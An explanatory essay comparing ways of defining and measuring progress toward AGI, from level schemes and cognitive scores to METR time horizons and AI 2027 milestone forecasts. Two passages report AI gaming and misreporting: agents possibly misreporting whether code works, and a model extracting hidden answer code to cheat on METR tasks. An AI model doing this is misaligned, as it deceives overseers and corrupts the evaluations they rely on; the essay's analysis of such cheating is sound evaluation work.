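The objection is correct, but the new grades are an improvement mainly at the narrow end of the scale. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet share a grade, even though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel credit Sonnet with tool use and better reasoning. The next grade requires a "majority" of domains, so it needs a list of domains and a way of counting them. It also requires a system to operate "successfully" but sets no standard of performance. The invented system could earn G.4 for being "Competent" in eight areas or "Expert" in six.

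Examiners can avoid deciding what share of tasks counts as "most" by reporting how many tasks the system reaches each level on. The invented system is at least "Emerging" on all ten tasks, at least "Competent" on eight, at least "Expert" on six and "Exceptional" on two. These four numbers contain more information than a single level or grade. They still depend on which ten tasks the examiners chose, and they don't give journalists or regulators the one-word summary that makes a level scheme attractive.

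### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI drew up its own five-level scheme in 2024. It presented the levels to employees on 9 July, according to the payments news site PYMNTS, and planned to share them with investors. According to Bloomberg's original report, *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward `human-level' problem solving*, executives and other senior leaders had put the levels together and considered them a work in progress.

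| Stage | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | Converse in ordinary language |
| 2. Reasoners | Solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate who has no tools |
| 3. Agents | Spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf |
| 4. Innovators | Come up with new innovations |
| 5. Organizations | Do the work of an organisation |

OpenAI told its staff that it was at the first stage of a scale it had written, and close to the second. It later announced where it stood on a milestone it had set, the AI research intern.

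Morris and colleagues order their levels by performance relative to skilled people. OpenAI's stages have no single measure; only the second includes a human comparison, and only the third includes a length of time. They seem to be ordered by how much a person can hand over: a reply, a problem, several days' work, the search for a new idea, and finally a whole enterprise. That makes them closer to DeepMind's autonomy levels than to its performance levels. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) was therefore wrong to claim that neither company's scheme allowed for autonomous AI. DeepMind's has a complete autonomy scale, and OpenAI's third stage describes an agent that works for days without supervision, which is autonomous in any ordinary sense.

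The stages needn't arrive in order. AlphaFold helps scientists make discoveries but can't hold a conversation, so it could contribute at the fourth stage without having reached the first. OpenAI presumably had one line of general models in mind. The sequence is plausible for those, since a model that reasons badly probably can't manage several days' work. But reasoning, acting and inventing can improve at the same time, which makes it unclear when one stage ends and the next begins.

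Reports also differ in how they word OpenAI's Innovator level. Axios, which takes its definitions from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced, describes an Innovator as AI that can "aid in invention". Bloomberg itself describes it as AI that can come up with innovations. A chatbot that helps an engineer brainstorm fits the first description but not necessarily the second.

Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was on the scale, but the stages don't mark it. "The work of an organization" is a looser standard than the charter's definition, because organisations range from a two-person travel agency to a national health service. AI that could run the travel agency would still be far from outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Axios worried that companies were just moving their vagueness "from one set of words to another",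 and this is a fair description of the stages as published. They are more useful as a product plan for showing staff and investors what OpenAI meant to build next.

### Ten cognitive domains and a single score

Another way to get the missing list of tasks is to draw on psychology, which has been testing people's mental abilities for more than a century. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human cognition into broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and many narrower ones. Psychologists arrived at these divisions largely by factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly.

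Hendrycks's team divides the marks equally among ten domains. A system that gets full marks in every domain scores 100 per cent and counts as AGI. The team published scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predicting what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding typing errors | 6 | 10 |
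| Mathematics | Working out a probability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Putting nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering last weekend's film | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Finding the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
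| Auditory processing | Telling which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly finding the largest of several numbers | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing, and another 13 came from mathematics and reasoning. Of the 43 points that GPT-5 still lacked, 23 were in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where it had not improved at all. A straight line through the two totals would reach 100 per cent in about 2029, but the lack of progress in those three areas makes this very weak evidence of when a system will get full marks.

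The equal weights are another choice. If knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted for 20 per cent each and the other seven domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 74 per cent. If memory storage counted for 30 per cent and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, it would score 44 per cent. Hendrycks's team chose equal weights to reward breadth, and accepts that other weights could be reasonable. The choice of weights therefore affects the score much as the share of tasks affects the level in the ten-task example, although the score changes gradually rather than in jumps.

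Adding up the domain scores can hide a serious weakness. A system could score 90 per cent overall with zero for long-term memory storage, and it would forget each day's work by the next morning. Hendrycks's team gives this example and recommends publishing the score for each domain alongside the total. The team also compares a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, but a sum doesn't fit that comparison very well. If the team had used the lowest domain score, or multiplied the scores together, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both have scored zero.

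Developers can work around some of these weaknesses. A model with no long-term memory can reread months of documents before each answer, and one that invents facts can look them up. Hendrycks's team calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and thinks they make systems look more general than they are. Rereading everything takes a lot of computation and stops working when a task builds on weeks of experience, which is a good reason to test memory separately. It is less clear that a workaround should earn no credit if it does the job, since many competent people rely on a diary.

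A full score is also harder for people to achieve than the definition's phrase "a well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks's team explains that 100 per cent represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, and that a college degree wouldn't be enough. A graduate who has forgotten calculus, for example, would lose marks. There is also no fixed set of questions. Anyone can test a system against the task descriptions with the best material available and publish a score, so different examiners may get different totals.

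In August 2026 the project page for *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57 per cent figure is for GPT-5, a 2025 model, so it is out of date as a measure of AI in late 2026.

Hendrycks's team distinguishes this concept of AGI from several functional endpoints. "Recursive AI" could do all AI research and produce much more advanced systems without people. "Replacement AI", which is much like HLMI, could do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones. Other endpoints are AI that could create a pandemic and AI that could attack critical infrastructure. The team expects that some of these could come before AGI and others after it, so a government worried about engineered pandemics would be unwise to wait for a score of 100 per cent before acting.

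### Cognitive profiles and human baselines

Google DeepMind has also drawn on psychology to design a test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) builds on "Levels of AGI" and shares three authors with it, including Morris. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

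In their procedure, examiners first test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen them in training, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. The examiners then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large, representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms in each faculty. The result is a profile with no total score, so nobody has to decide how much weight each faculty gets.

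The human sample is the main advance. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing tests, such as the one by Hendrycks's team, for incomplete coverage and a lack of robust comparisons with people. Testing a sample of people would show how they actually perform, including graduates who have forgotten calculus.

The earlier scheme, however, compared systems only with adults who had the relevant skill, while this sample also includes adults without it. Suppose one adult in 20 can translate legal Spanish, and all of them do it better than everyone else. A system that equals the median translator is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults but at the 97.5th percentile of the whole sample. To reach the 99th percentile of the sample, it only has to beat 80 per cent of the translators, which would not make it "Expert" in the earlier scheme. The difference will be smaller for abilities that everyone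 has, such as attention, but a percentile from one DeepMind scheme still can't be carried over to the other.

Percentiles in ten separate faculties are also hard to combine. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median in all ten as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample, which is true of each faculty separately but not necessarily of all ten together. If the faculties were independent, a system just above the median in each would match only about one person in 1,000 in all ten (0.5^10). People who do well in one faculty tend to do well in others, so the actual share would be larger, but it could hardly exceed half. At the 99th percentile the problem nearly disappears, because the system would match at least 90 per cent of people in all ten faculties at once. Burnell and colleagues call this matching "almost anyone", though they would still want further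 scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

The two projects also treat tools differently. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in search or note-taking, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and users never use the model on its own. A model that kept good notes could therefore do well on memory, while Hendrycks's team might treat the notes as a contortion. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their approach has an awkward result, since a model becomes "more intelligent" when someone gives it better software, rather like a person who picks up a calculator. They also leave out speed, which depends partly on hardware and network connections, and would measure it separately, whereas Hendrycks's team gives it a tenth of the total score.

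The profiles Burnell and colleagues show are hypothetical, because they don't think existing benchmarks are good enough to produce real ones. They find large gaps in the benchmarks' coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and DeepMind was working with academics on private tests to fill them. Their measurement is still a plan, while Hendrycks's team has published scores from a rougher one.

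Neither set of abilities quite fits the "Levels of AGI" scheme. Morris and colleagues warned that psychological tests designed for people may lack ecological validity for machines. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that she had much the same doubt about human exams that Davis had expressed to the OECD. Burnell and colleagues accept that a cognitive profile can't replace testing a system on the actual work. They suggest using cognitive tests to explain why systems fail, and tests such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to decide on deployment and predict economic effects.

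### Whether people are the right yardstick

All of these measurements compare machines with people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a mistake because human intelligence isn't general. Evolution made people good at what survival required, and people don't notice the much larger range of things they can't do. For example, Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that beats him. One of the paper's four authors is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and a prominent critic of language models.

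Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk answer that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would do well in every computable environment. They claim the brain is general in a weaker sense, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, and can in practice handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

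The level schemes don't depend on which side is right about the brain. A unit of measurement doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. James Watt rated steam engines in horsepower because his customers used horses, and people likewise compare machines with workers and students because they want to know which human tasks a machine can take over. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural". If she is right, a total score loses much of its meaning, but it is still meaningful to say that a system translates better than nine out of ten translators.

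Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that no system with limited resources could perform well at everything, and apply this to Morris and colleagues' definition. They rely partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says roughly that no learning method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems. But most possible problems are patternless and of no interest. A "Competent AGI" has to do well only at most cognitive tasks that people do, a far smaller set with much shared structure.

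Their criticism is more convincing where machines are already better than people. Every chess program that can beat Carlsen gets the same grade, "Superhuman", however much the programs differ. Human percentiles also can't be used to compare systems at tasks that no person can do. As machines overtake people at more tasks, a scale that stops at the best human will distinguish between fewer of them.

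Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as an alternative, meaning AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns something new. The first half of the definition still relies on comparison with humans. The second half depends on which tasks are useful, and they acknowledge that they haven't defined utility.

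Measuring speed of learning also requires a standard of performance. If one system learns to file tax returns in an hour and gets 80 per cent right, while another takes a day and gets 99 per cent right, which one learns faster depends on the standard chosen. A third system, already trained on millions of tax returns, would need no time at all, but that would reflect its training rather than how well it adapts. Chollet's definition of intelligence accounts for a system's prior knowledge and experience, and his ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to test people and machines on problems that neither has practised. Goldfeder and colleagues consider their definition closest to his, but their stated measure is speed alone, with no adjustment for prior knowledge or experience.

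## Milestone sequences and task time horizons

The AI Futures Project forecasts advanced AI as a series of milestones, each of which is expected to bring the next one sooner. The group is best known for AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which automated programming leads to superintelligence within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, its executive director, makes the forecasts with colleagues including Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead. Readers can check a series of milestones at more points than a single date for AGI, as long as somebody can tell when AI has reached each one.

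### From coder to superintelligence

AI 2027 set numerical thresholds for its first milestone, the superhuman coder. An AI company would have to be able to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it had research engineers, using only 5 per cent of its computing power. Each copy would have to do the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 100 engineers would then have 3,000 copies, which could do as much coding as 90,000 engineers as good as its best. The next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, had to match the best human researcher, work faster, and be cheap enough to run in large numbers.

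AI Futures Project now defines its early milestones by a choice that a company would make. The wordings below follow its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and, for the AI researcher, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

| Milestone | Definition | Speed, cost and copies |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | No figures, but all three affect the choice |
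| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI | No figures, but all three affect the choice |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | None stated |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | None stated |

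An AI that codes brilliantly but costs too much to run in quantity would not be an AC, because the company would rather keep its engineers. The definition still sets a much lower bar than the one for the superhuman coder. Suppose a company's engineers could build 100 features a year without AI, the AI could build 110 without the engineers, and together they build 300. The company would give up the engineers before the AI, so it has an AC, yet losing the engineers would reduce its output by almost two-thirds. A company could therefore have an AC without laying anyone off. Because no company has to choose between its engineers and its AI, outsiders would have to rely on what its managers say they would choose.

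### How one milestone leads to the next

The group's model tracks "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for software improvements that get more out of it. As effective compute grows, AI does more of the coding and improves in "research taste", the ability to choose experiments worth running. Both changes speed up work on software, which raises effective compute further.

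Suppose human researchers without AI would need six years to turn an AC into a SAR. If the AC makes progress four times as fast, the step takes 18 months. If the speed-up rises to eight times halfway through the work, the first half takes nine months and the second four and a half, for a total of 13.5 months. The forecast depends on how long the step would take people without AI and on how much AI speeds it up, and nobody has measured either directly.

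Some steps may take a fixed time no matter how good the AI is. Until August 2026 the model left out the time needed to retrain a system with new algorithms, and adding it lowered the model's probability of very fast progress after AC. Halstead suspects the model has other omissions of this kind. In his own forecast, he gives a 25 per cent chance that a step like this keeps AC and TED-AI at least six months apart.

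The definitions mostly determine the order of the milestones, but not how far apart they are. Virtually all cognitive tasks include AI research, which includes coding, so TED-AI could hardly come before AC. The gaps in the forecast come from its model, in which AI takes over coding first and research taste is the main thing still missing. That assumption may be wrong. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 already matched expert humans in research taste, at least on tasks with checkable answers. If that holds for research in general, a SAR could follow an AC almost immediately. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested showed much poorer judgement, but on open-ended questions.

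Halstead also thinks that alignment problems could delay the first milestone, AC. If a company's AI agents wrote excellent code but sometimes misreported whether it worked, the company would be reluctant to rely on AI alone, so better coding might not bring AC any closer.

### METR's time horizon

To predict when AC will arrive, the group first needs a measure of how close current systems are. It originally used METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced as a way to express what AI can do in terms of human working time. METR measures it in four steps:

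1. People with the relevant expertise do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. An AI model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the length of the tasks.
4. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it crosses 80 per cent.

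If *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, the curve gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*). The number *k* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR's first results for Opus 4.5 put its 50 per cent horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon at 27 minutes. Those two points determine the whole curve, with *k* at about 0.58.

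| Chance of success | Length of task, in human time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | METR |
| 80% | 27 minutes | METR |
| 90% | About 7 minutes | Calculated from the curve |
| 95% | About 2 minutes | Calculated from the curve |

Task lengths in a time horizon measure how long people take to do the tasks. A model with a five-hour horizon may finish or fail a five-hour task in ten minutes. The figure also doesn't mean that the model can replace a person for five hours, since half of its attempts at such tasks fail.

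The time a task takes humans is a sensible measure of its difficulty because it predicts well whether AI agents will succeed. METR explains in its summary of the paper that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with any single step. But tasks of the same length can differ enormously in difficulty. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50 per cent horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. A model's horizon therefore depends on the mix of tasks used to measure it.

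METR's mix of tasks is not much like a job. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin complains that the tasks are contrived, which he says METR admits, and that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. A computer can score every task, none involves working with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. All four differences probably make the tasks easier for AI than ordinary work of the same length. They are a strong objection to treating the time horizon as the length of job a firm could hand over to AI, but a weaker objection to using it to compare models, because all the models face the same tasks.

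### From a horizon to a date

A simple extrapolation uses a starting horizon, a doubling time and a target horizon. The number of doublings is log₂(target horizon ÷ starting horizon), and multiplying it by the doubling time gives the projected time to reach the target.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80 per cent horizon an AC would need, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Opus 4.5 had an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes in November 2025. At 2,000 working hours a year, one year of work is about 4,400 times as long, which is 12.1 doublings, compared with 13.7 for three years of work. At four months each, 12.1 doublings take just over four years.

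| Doubling time | Target of three years' work | Target of one year's work |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | March 2032 | June 2031 |
| 4 months | June 2030 | December 2029 |

Cutting the target to a third removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings, whatever the starting horizon. At four months per doubling, that moves the date about six months earlier. The shorter doubling time accounts for 21 of the 27 months between the latest date and the earliest.

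Kokotajlo's actual median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His dates are earlier than those in the table partly because he started from newer models, and partly because the group expects the trend to speed up as AC gets close. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches one year of work in April 2028 and three years of work less than two months later, so the choice of target hardly matters. It becomes infinite after 40 months. Assuming this acceleration instead of a steady trend makes the date 20 months earlier.

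Others expect the trend to slow. In a post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of computing spending.

It is also unclear why a year should be enough. Kokotajlo has argued that an AC only has to reach a kind of escape velocity, where its horizon grows so quickly that it always exceeds the length of the next task. One of his co-authors wrote on the AI Futures Project blog that he didn't feel he fully understood this argument. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) list the uncertain target as one of the "huge weaknesses" of time horizons, and doubt whether any finite horizon corresponds to AC.

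In that August update they came to prefer "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2 at the time and would be 20 at AC. He expected the uplift minus 1 to double every five months. Going from 1 to 19 would then take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028.

The target is clearer than with time horizons, but the starting point is much less certain. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April 2026, which is probably too high. If the other two estimates stay the same, AC would arrive in spring 2030 with an uplift of 1.04 and in September 2027 with an uplift of 4.

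### The forecasts of 2026

The forecasts from August and November 2026 assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The group admits that it had not been clear about this before August, so the earlier dates may not be strictly comparable with the later ones. The dates are medians unless labeled otherwise in the table.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC, before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | None |
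| AC, April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | None |
| AC, August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| SAR, November 2026 | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The last change is larger than it looks because SAR is a harder milestone than AC. In August, Lifland put AC in 2030, with an 80 per cent range from June 2027 to October 2070. Less than three months later, he thought AI would probably pass AC and reach SAR by the end of 2027. The group also gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028.

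In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is close to the sustained doubling in Anthropic's safety threshold but below it. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent.

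Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and measured progress by scores on well-specified tests. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Lifland and colleagues support the new forecast with several methods, whose central dates for SAR range from February 2027 to mid-2028. The methods include extrapolating research taste, staff reports of uplift, and the grades in Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. Most of them rely on evidence from the same company over the same few months, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

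The authors got the earliest date by running their existing model many times and keeping only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. This is a reasonable way to update a model if its structure is right. But the speed-up was very unlikely under the model, which is a sign that the structure may be wrong, and the rare runs that matched could have matched for the wrong reasons. When the authors kept only runs that also had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later. They looked for the model's mistakes and reached no strong conclusion.

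In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worries that people are treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome instead of one possibility. He also thinks much of the change was overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months.

### Grading AI 2027 against events

AI 2027 made enough specific predictions for its authors to grade it. They compare how far each measure has moved with how far the scenario predicted it would have moved by then, and express the result as a pace. In April 2026, they judged that events were moving about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. In August, they put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

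A pace can also be turned into a forecast. If the scenario places an event 21 months after its start, the event would come after 28 months at a pace of 75 per cent and after 35 months at 60 per cent. The August update gives mid-2027 for AC at a pace of 75 per cent and early 2028 at 60 per cent.

An average can hide large differences between the measures. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, objected that the 65 per cent figure mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, while uplift had reached only 17 per cent of the predicted value. Revenue was at 80 per cent. The scenario's writers attribute part of the uplift shortfall to having since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. The shortfall matters because uplift drives the scenario from one milestone to the next, so building all the predicted data centres without any of the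 predicted uplift would not put the world on course for an intelligence explosion.

By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Progress may really have jumped, but such a rapid change from well behind to well ahead also suggests that the estimates are too rough to show whether the scenario is on schedule.

The authors report mixed results for the story itself. They think the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", fits events well. The mid-2026 chapter describes China combining its AI projects and prioritizing chip acquisition, which they think has generally not happened. They consider the prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind basically right. Their largest error was in predicting public interest in AI, as measured by the survey they had chosen, although they think people pay much more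 attention to AI than a year ago and wonder whether they picked a poor measure.

### A milestone without the expected effect

AI could pass one of these milestones without having the effect the sequence predicts. A company might get an AC, yet progress might barely speed up because its researchers were still waiting for experiments to finish. In the invented project with 25 tasks, AI could lead 24 of the tasks without doubling the pace.

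Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts part of this objection. He separates when AI will fully automate AI research from whether progress will then keep accelerating. METR's report persuaded him that full automation is much closer, but made him only moderately more confident in an intelligence explosion. He thinks a roughly twofold speed-up from extra AI labour shows that AI can help despite a shortage of computing power. The shortage could still limit progress later, when labour is so plentiful that researchers have far more ideas than they have the computing power to test.

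The objection applies less to the November forecast than to earlier ones, because the November forecast starts from an estimate of the effect instead of a coding score. The effect is also larger than it sounds. If progress were proportional to the square root of labour times computing power, labour would have to grow 2.9-fold to raise the pace 1.7-fold with computing power fixed. But this supports the dates for AC and SAR more than the dates for later milestones.

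In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam doubts that even the early effects are as large as the forecasts imply. He points to records of real work, where agents manage much shorter tasks than on METR's test. In these records, OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 predicted. On its own research tasks, OpenAI reported success rates of 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours and 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight, which suggest a 50 per cent horizon of only about two hours in October 2026. The same rough calculation gives about 50 minutes in March, so this horizon was doubling every five months. Naam is therefore right that agents' performance on real work lags far behind the benchmark, but it may still be growing rapidly from a lower starting point.

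### When the measure runs out first

A different problem with time horizons is that METR's tasks stopped being hard enough long before any model reached the target for AC. METR can place a model on the curve only if the model fails some tasks and completes others. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact.

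Claude Mythos Preview then reached a time horizon of roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!). METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks. Kokotajlo's target of one year of work is about 125 times as long, or seven doublings away, and requires an 80 per cent success rate instead of 50 per cent.

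METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR warned that its time horizon estimate for the model depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts.

Evaluators can count a run in which the model cheated as a failure, count it as a success, or leave it out. Suppose that in 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks, a model completes 40 honestly, fails 30 and cheats on 30. The last column shows the model's time horizon if its curve is as shallow as Opus 4.5's.

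| Treatment of cheating | Success rate at eight hours | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 40% | 4 hours |
| Left out | 57% | 13 hours |
| Success | 70% | 34 hours |

In this invented example, one model's results can support time horizons that differ by a factor of eight. Counting cheating as failure is the best reading for a company that wants honest work, but it may underestimate ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task properly.

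In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replies to the claim that models have become too capable for METR's test to measure by pointing out that this is true only at a 50 per cent success rate. If METR required 80 or 95 per cent, the test would still have plenty of room to measure improvement. This is a good reply for now, particularly since Kokotajlo's target uses the 80 per cent horizon, but measuring a one-year horizon at any success rate requires tasks about that long. Paying one person $150 an hour to do one such task once would cost $300,000.

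METR has since extended its tests, and published its latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks include much longer ones, whose difficulty METR partly estimates, and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Designing good evaluations is an ordinary part of AI research, so progress in coding may be a poor guide to progress towards SAR.

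Forecasters can also switch measures when one reaches its ceiling. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often do so within two years, and they recommend following several imperfect indicators instead of relying on one. The AI Futures Project did this when it added uplift and revenue in August. Revenue has no ceiling, but it depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, and the project still has to guess how much revenue a company with an AC would have.

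METR's "expenditure horizon" has no built-in ceiling either. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains it as the budget at which an AI system and human researchers achieve the same improvement for the same money. The AI is the better buy only below that budget. METR tried the metric on a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where people spend about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The six models it tested had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300, so people were the better buy for larger budgets. The metric accounts for cost, as a company does when choosing between engineers and AI, but these figures come from a single competition, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

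## The September 2026 claims that AGI has arrived

Within days of OpenAI releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, two industry leaders said that AGI existed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the release as the start of "the AGI era". He thought people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, potentially with Astra, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived."

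AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published four days later, points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Gary Marcus had made the same complaint within hours of Huang's post. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a blog post from the consultancy Forrester, quotes him as writing that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Both executives had a commercial interest, since OpenAI charges for Astra and Nvidia makes the chips that models run on. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly questioned whether the term "AGI" was useful, but Aguilera Briones notes that the company kept raising money on the promise of building it.

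People who hear such a claim will supply their own definition. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI to a very large online audience, says the public takes AGI to mean computers that are as intelligent as people and can do most or all knowledge work. Brockman may have meant something much weaker, but because he was announcing a new era, he needed a definition that Astra met and its predecessors didn't. Systems from 2024 and 2025 could already outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, so a definition that required only this would be too weak. The best candidate is a definition based on learning.

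### ARC-AGI and Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI is a series of tests based on François Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency in learning new skills. The early versions consist of puzzles with coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so knowing a lot of facts helps little.

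The third version, ARC-AGI-3, is interactive. An AI agent enters an unfamiliar environment with no written instructions. It has to work out the goal and how the environment responds to its actions, then plan a way to reach the goal. In an invented example, the agent might have to discover that one key moves a block, that touching a wall changes the block's colour, and that a door opens only for a block of the right colour.

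Finishing a level in few moves is therefore stronger evidence of learning than just finishing it. A person might open the door after 40 moves, while a program that tries key combinations at random might need 4,000. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, found that Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

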